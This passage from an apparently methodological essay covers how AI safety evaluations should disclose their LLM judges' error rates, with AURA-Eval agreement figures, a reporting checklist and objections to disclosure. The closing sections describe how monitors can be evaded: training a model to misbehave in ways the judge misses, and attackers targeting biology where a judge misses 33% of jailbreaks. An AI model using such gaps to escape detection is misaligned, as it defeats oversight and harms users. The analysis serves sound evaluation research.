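
With a single TPR and FPR for the judge, readers can correct each model's rate but can't trust the comparison between models. In the example, that single pair makes A look more than twice as bad as B, and only separate TPRs and FPRs for each model show that the two are nearly tied.

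If the evaluator also releases the labels and scores for each transcript, readers can calculate confidence intervals that account for several transcripts coming from one scenario, try another cut-off, or measure the miss rate for one kind of harm. If the transcripts are available too, they can dispute individual labels and run a different judge on the same set. Gao's comparison of jailbreak judges was possible only because HarmBench's developers had released completions with three human labels each.

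### What recent evaluations disclose

Practice varies widely, even among evaluations that validate their judges carefully. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks and respond to them safely. It cuts off a record of an agent's work just before a risky decision, has the model under test write the next step, and has a panel of three judges vote on whether that step is safe. The leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when there was a safe way to complete the task, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when there was none.

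A panel of five judges agreed with people on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases, or 78.6% (interval 68.7% to 86.0%). People agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases on which the judges were divided, so agreement over the whole benchmark is probably higher. If it were only 78.6%, a reported rate of 7% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 0% to 28%. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label 97.4% of the time. A reader could reweight the agreement figure using the share of unanimous verdicts in the full results.

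The 78.6% also comes from a five-judge panel, whereas the published results were produced by three judges. Across all the validation questions, including those about whether the agent had noticed the risk, the three-judge panel was right 74.7% of the time and the five-judge panel 76.5%. The difference is small, but a correction should use the errors of the panel that did the scoring.

Shang and colleagues also tested for one kind of unequal error, since each judge came from a company whose models were under test and might have favoured those models. They replaced the judge in question with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had the panel rescore the outputs. The share of safe verdicts moved by at most 2.0 points, while the closest leading and open-weight models were 12.9 points apart, so such favouritism can't explain the gap. The test wouldn't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as leniency towards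 well-written reasoning.

Several evaluations discussed earlier give readers other kinds of information:

| Evaluation | What it discloses about its judge | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Rank correlation with people on 40 transcripts | Assess the ranking, but not correct a rate |
| Shang and colleagues | Agreement with people on each question, with human–human agreement | Put rough limits on the error |
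| Kumar and colleagues | Errors among flagged and unflagged responses | Correct an overall rate, with assumptions about the sample |
| MUSE | Precision and recall on a sample chosen by the judge's verdicts | Reconstruct the counts and reweight them |
| *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* | TPR and FPR from 320 blind labels | Correct an overall rate and give an interval |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Miss rates by target model and kind of harm | Check whether misses could distort a comparison |
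| GPT-5.5 system card | Recall on transcripts labelled as severe or borderline | Weigh a claim that no severe cases occurred |

OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-5.5 suits a finding of absence, but correcting a rate also requires the false positive rate. Adequate disclosure therefore depends on the claim, and an evaluator who publishes both a rate and a finding of absence needs to support each separately.

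### A reporting checklist

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with a checklist for reports that rely on a judge. It asks evaluators to:

1. State what quantity they are estimating, whether they corrected it, and how.
2. Treat a single model's rate and a comparison between models as separate problems.
3. Say whether the models share one set of human labels or have their own, and how many labels there are. Sharing needs a justification.
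4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they cover. If the models answered the same prompts, the calculation should keep the answers paired.
5. Report the judge's TPR, specificity and TPR − FPR, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, report how much TPR − FPR differs between the models, again with an interval.
7. Weaken the claim when these figures show a problem, instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

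The last item is the most important and the easiest to ignore. If three corrections give three different answers, as in the biology example, the evaluator should not publish one of them as the result.

For misbehaviour rates, the sixth item should require separate figures for the differences in TPR and FPR. If a judge's TPR and FPR are both 4 points higher on one model than on the other, TPR − FPR is the same for both, but the extra false alarms alone can create a gap of nearly 4 points between the models' measured rates of a rare behaviour. The checklist would also be stronger if it covered how the evaluator chose the transcripts to label. For the curriculum-learning result, the corrected rate is either 11% or 22%, depending on that choice.

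Much of this can be reported briefly. For each model, four counts are enough to calculate the TPR, the FPR and their intervals: the labelled positives, how many of them the judge flagged, the labelled negatives, and how many of those it flagged. If the sample isn't random within each class, the evaluator should also report the sampling weights.

### Objections to full disclosure

Measuring error rates separately for each model multiplies the labelling, which is a serious objection. Finding a 4-point difference in FPR between A and B would take about 750 negatives, or 125 hours at ten minutes each, and many teams can't do that for every model they test. This limits how much they can measure, but once people have labelled the transcripts, publishing the counts takes almost no extra work. A team with few labels can still publish its counts with their wide intervals, and drop any comparison that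 the intervals don't support.

Disclosing the error rates could also mislead. In the biology example, the shared correction moved the estimate further from the truth, so a reader with only one TPR and FPR might have done better not to correct the rates. This is a good reason to say which models the labels came from. Withholding the error rates wouldn't help, because the interval for the uncorrected comparison also excluded the truth.

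Disclosure also creates a risk, because a developer who has the judge's prompt and a set of harmful transcripts that it missed could, deliberately or not, train a model to misbehave in ways the judge doesn't flag. The reported rate of misbehaviour would then fall while the true rate stayed the same. It is easy to use the same judge in both training and evaluation. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to select the safe and unsafe responses for training and to score the trained models. This is a practical way to clean a dataset, but it means that the models learned partly from the judge's labels, including its mistakes. Harmful responses that the judge mislabelled as safe could have entered the training data as good examples, and the same judge would later have passed similar responses from the trained models.

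This is a good reason to keep some transcripts private, but a weak reason to hide error rates. Four counts per model give developers almost nothing to train on. Access to the judge gives them far more, and anyone can already use GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator can publish the counts for every model, release some of the labelled transcripts, and keep the rest for checking later models. If the judge's TPR is much lower on a new model than on older ones, training against the judge is one possible explanation, and fresh human labels are the only way to find out.

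Detailed miss rates might also help attackers. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its judge misses 33% of real jailbreaks in biology. If a company used the same judge to monitor its users, attackers who saw that figure would know to target biology. It is therefore reasonable for the evaluator to give the exact figures only to an outside auditor and publish a corrected rate with its interval. Readers have to trust the auditor for the correction, but they still get a better estimate than the judge's raw count.
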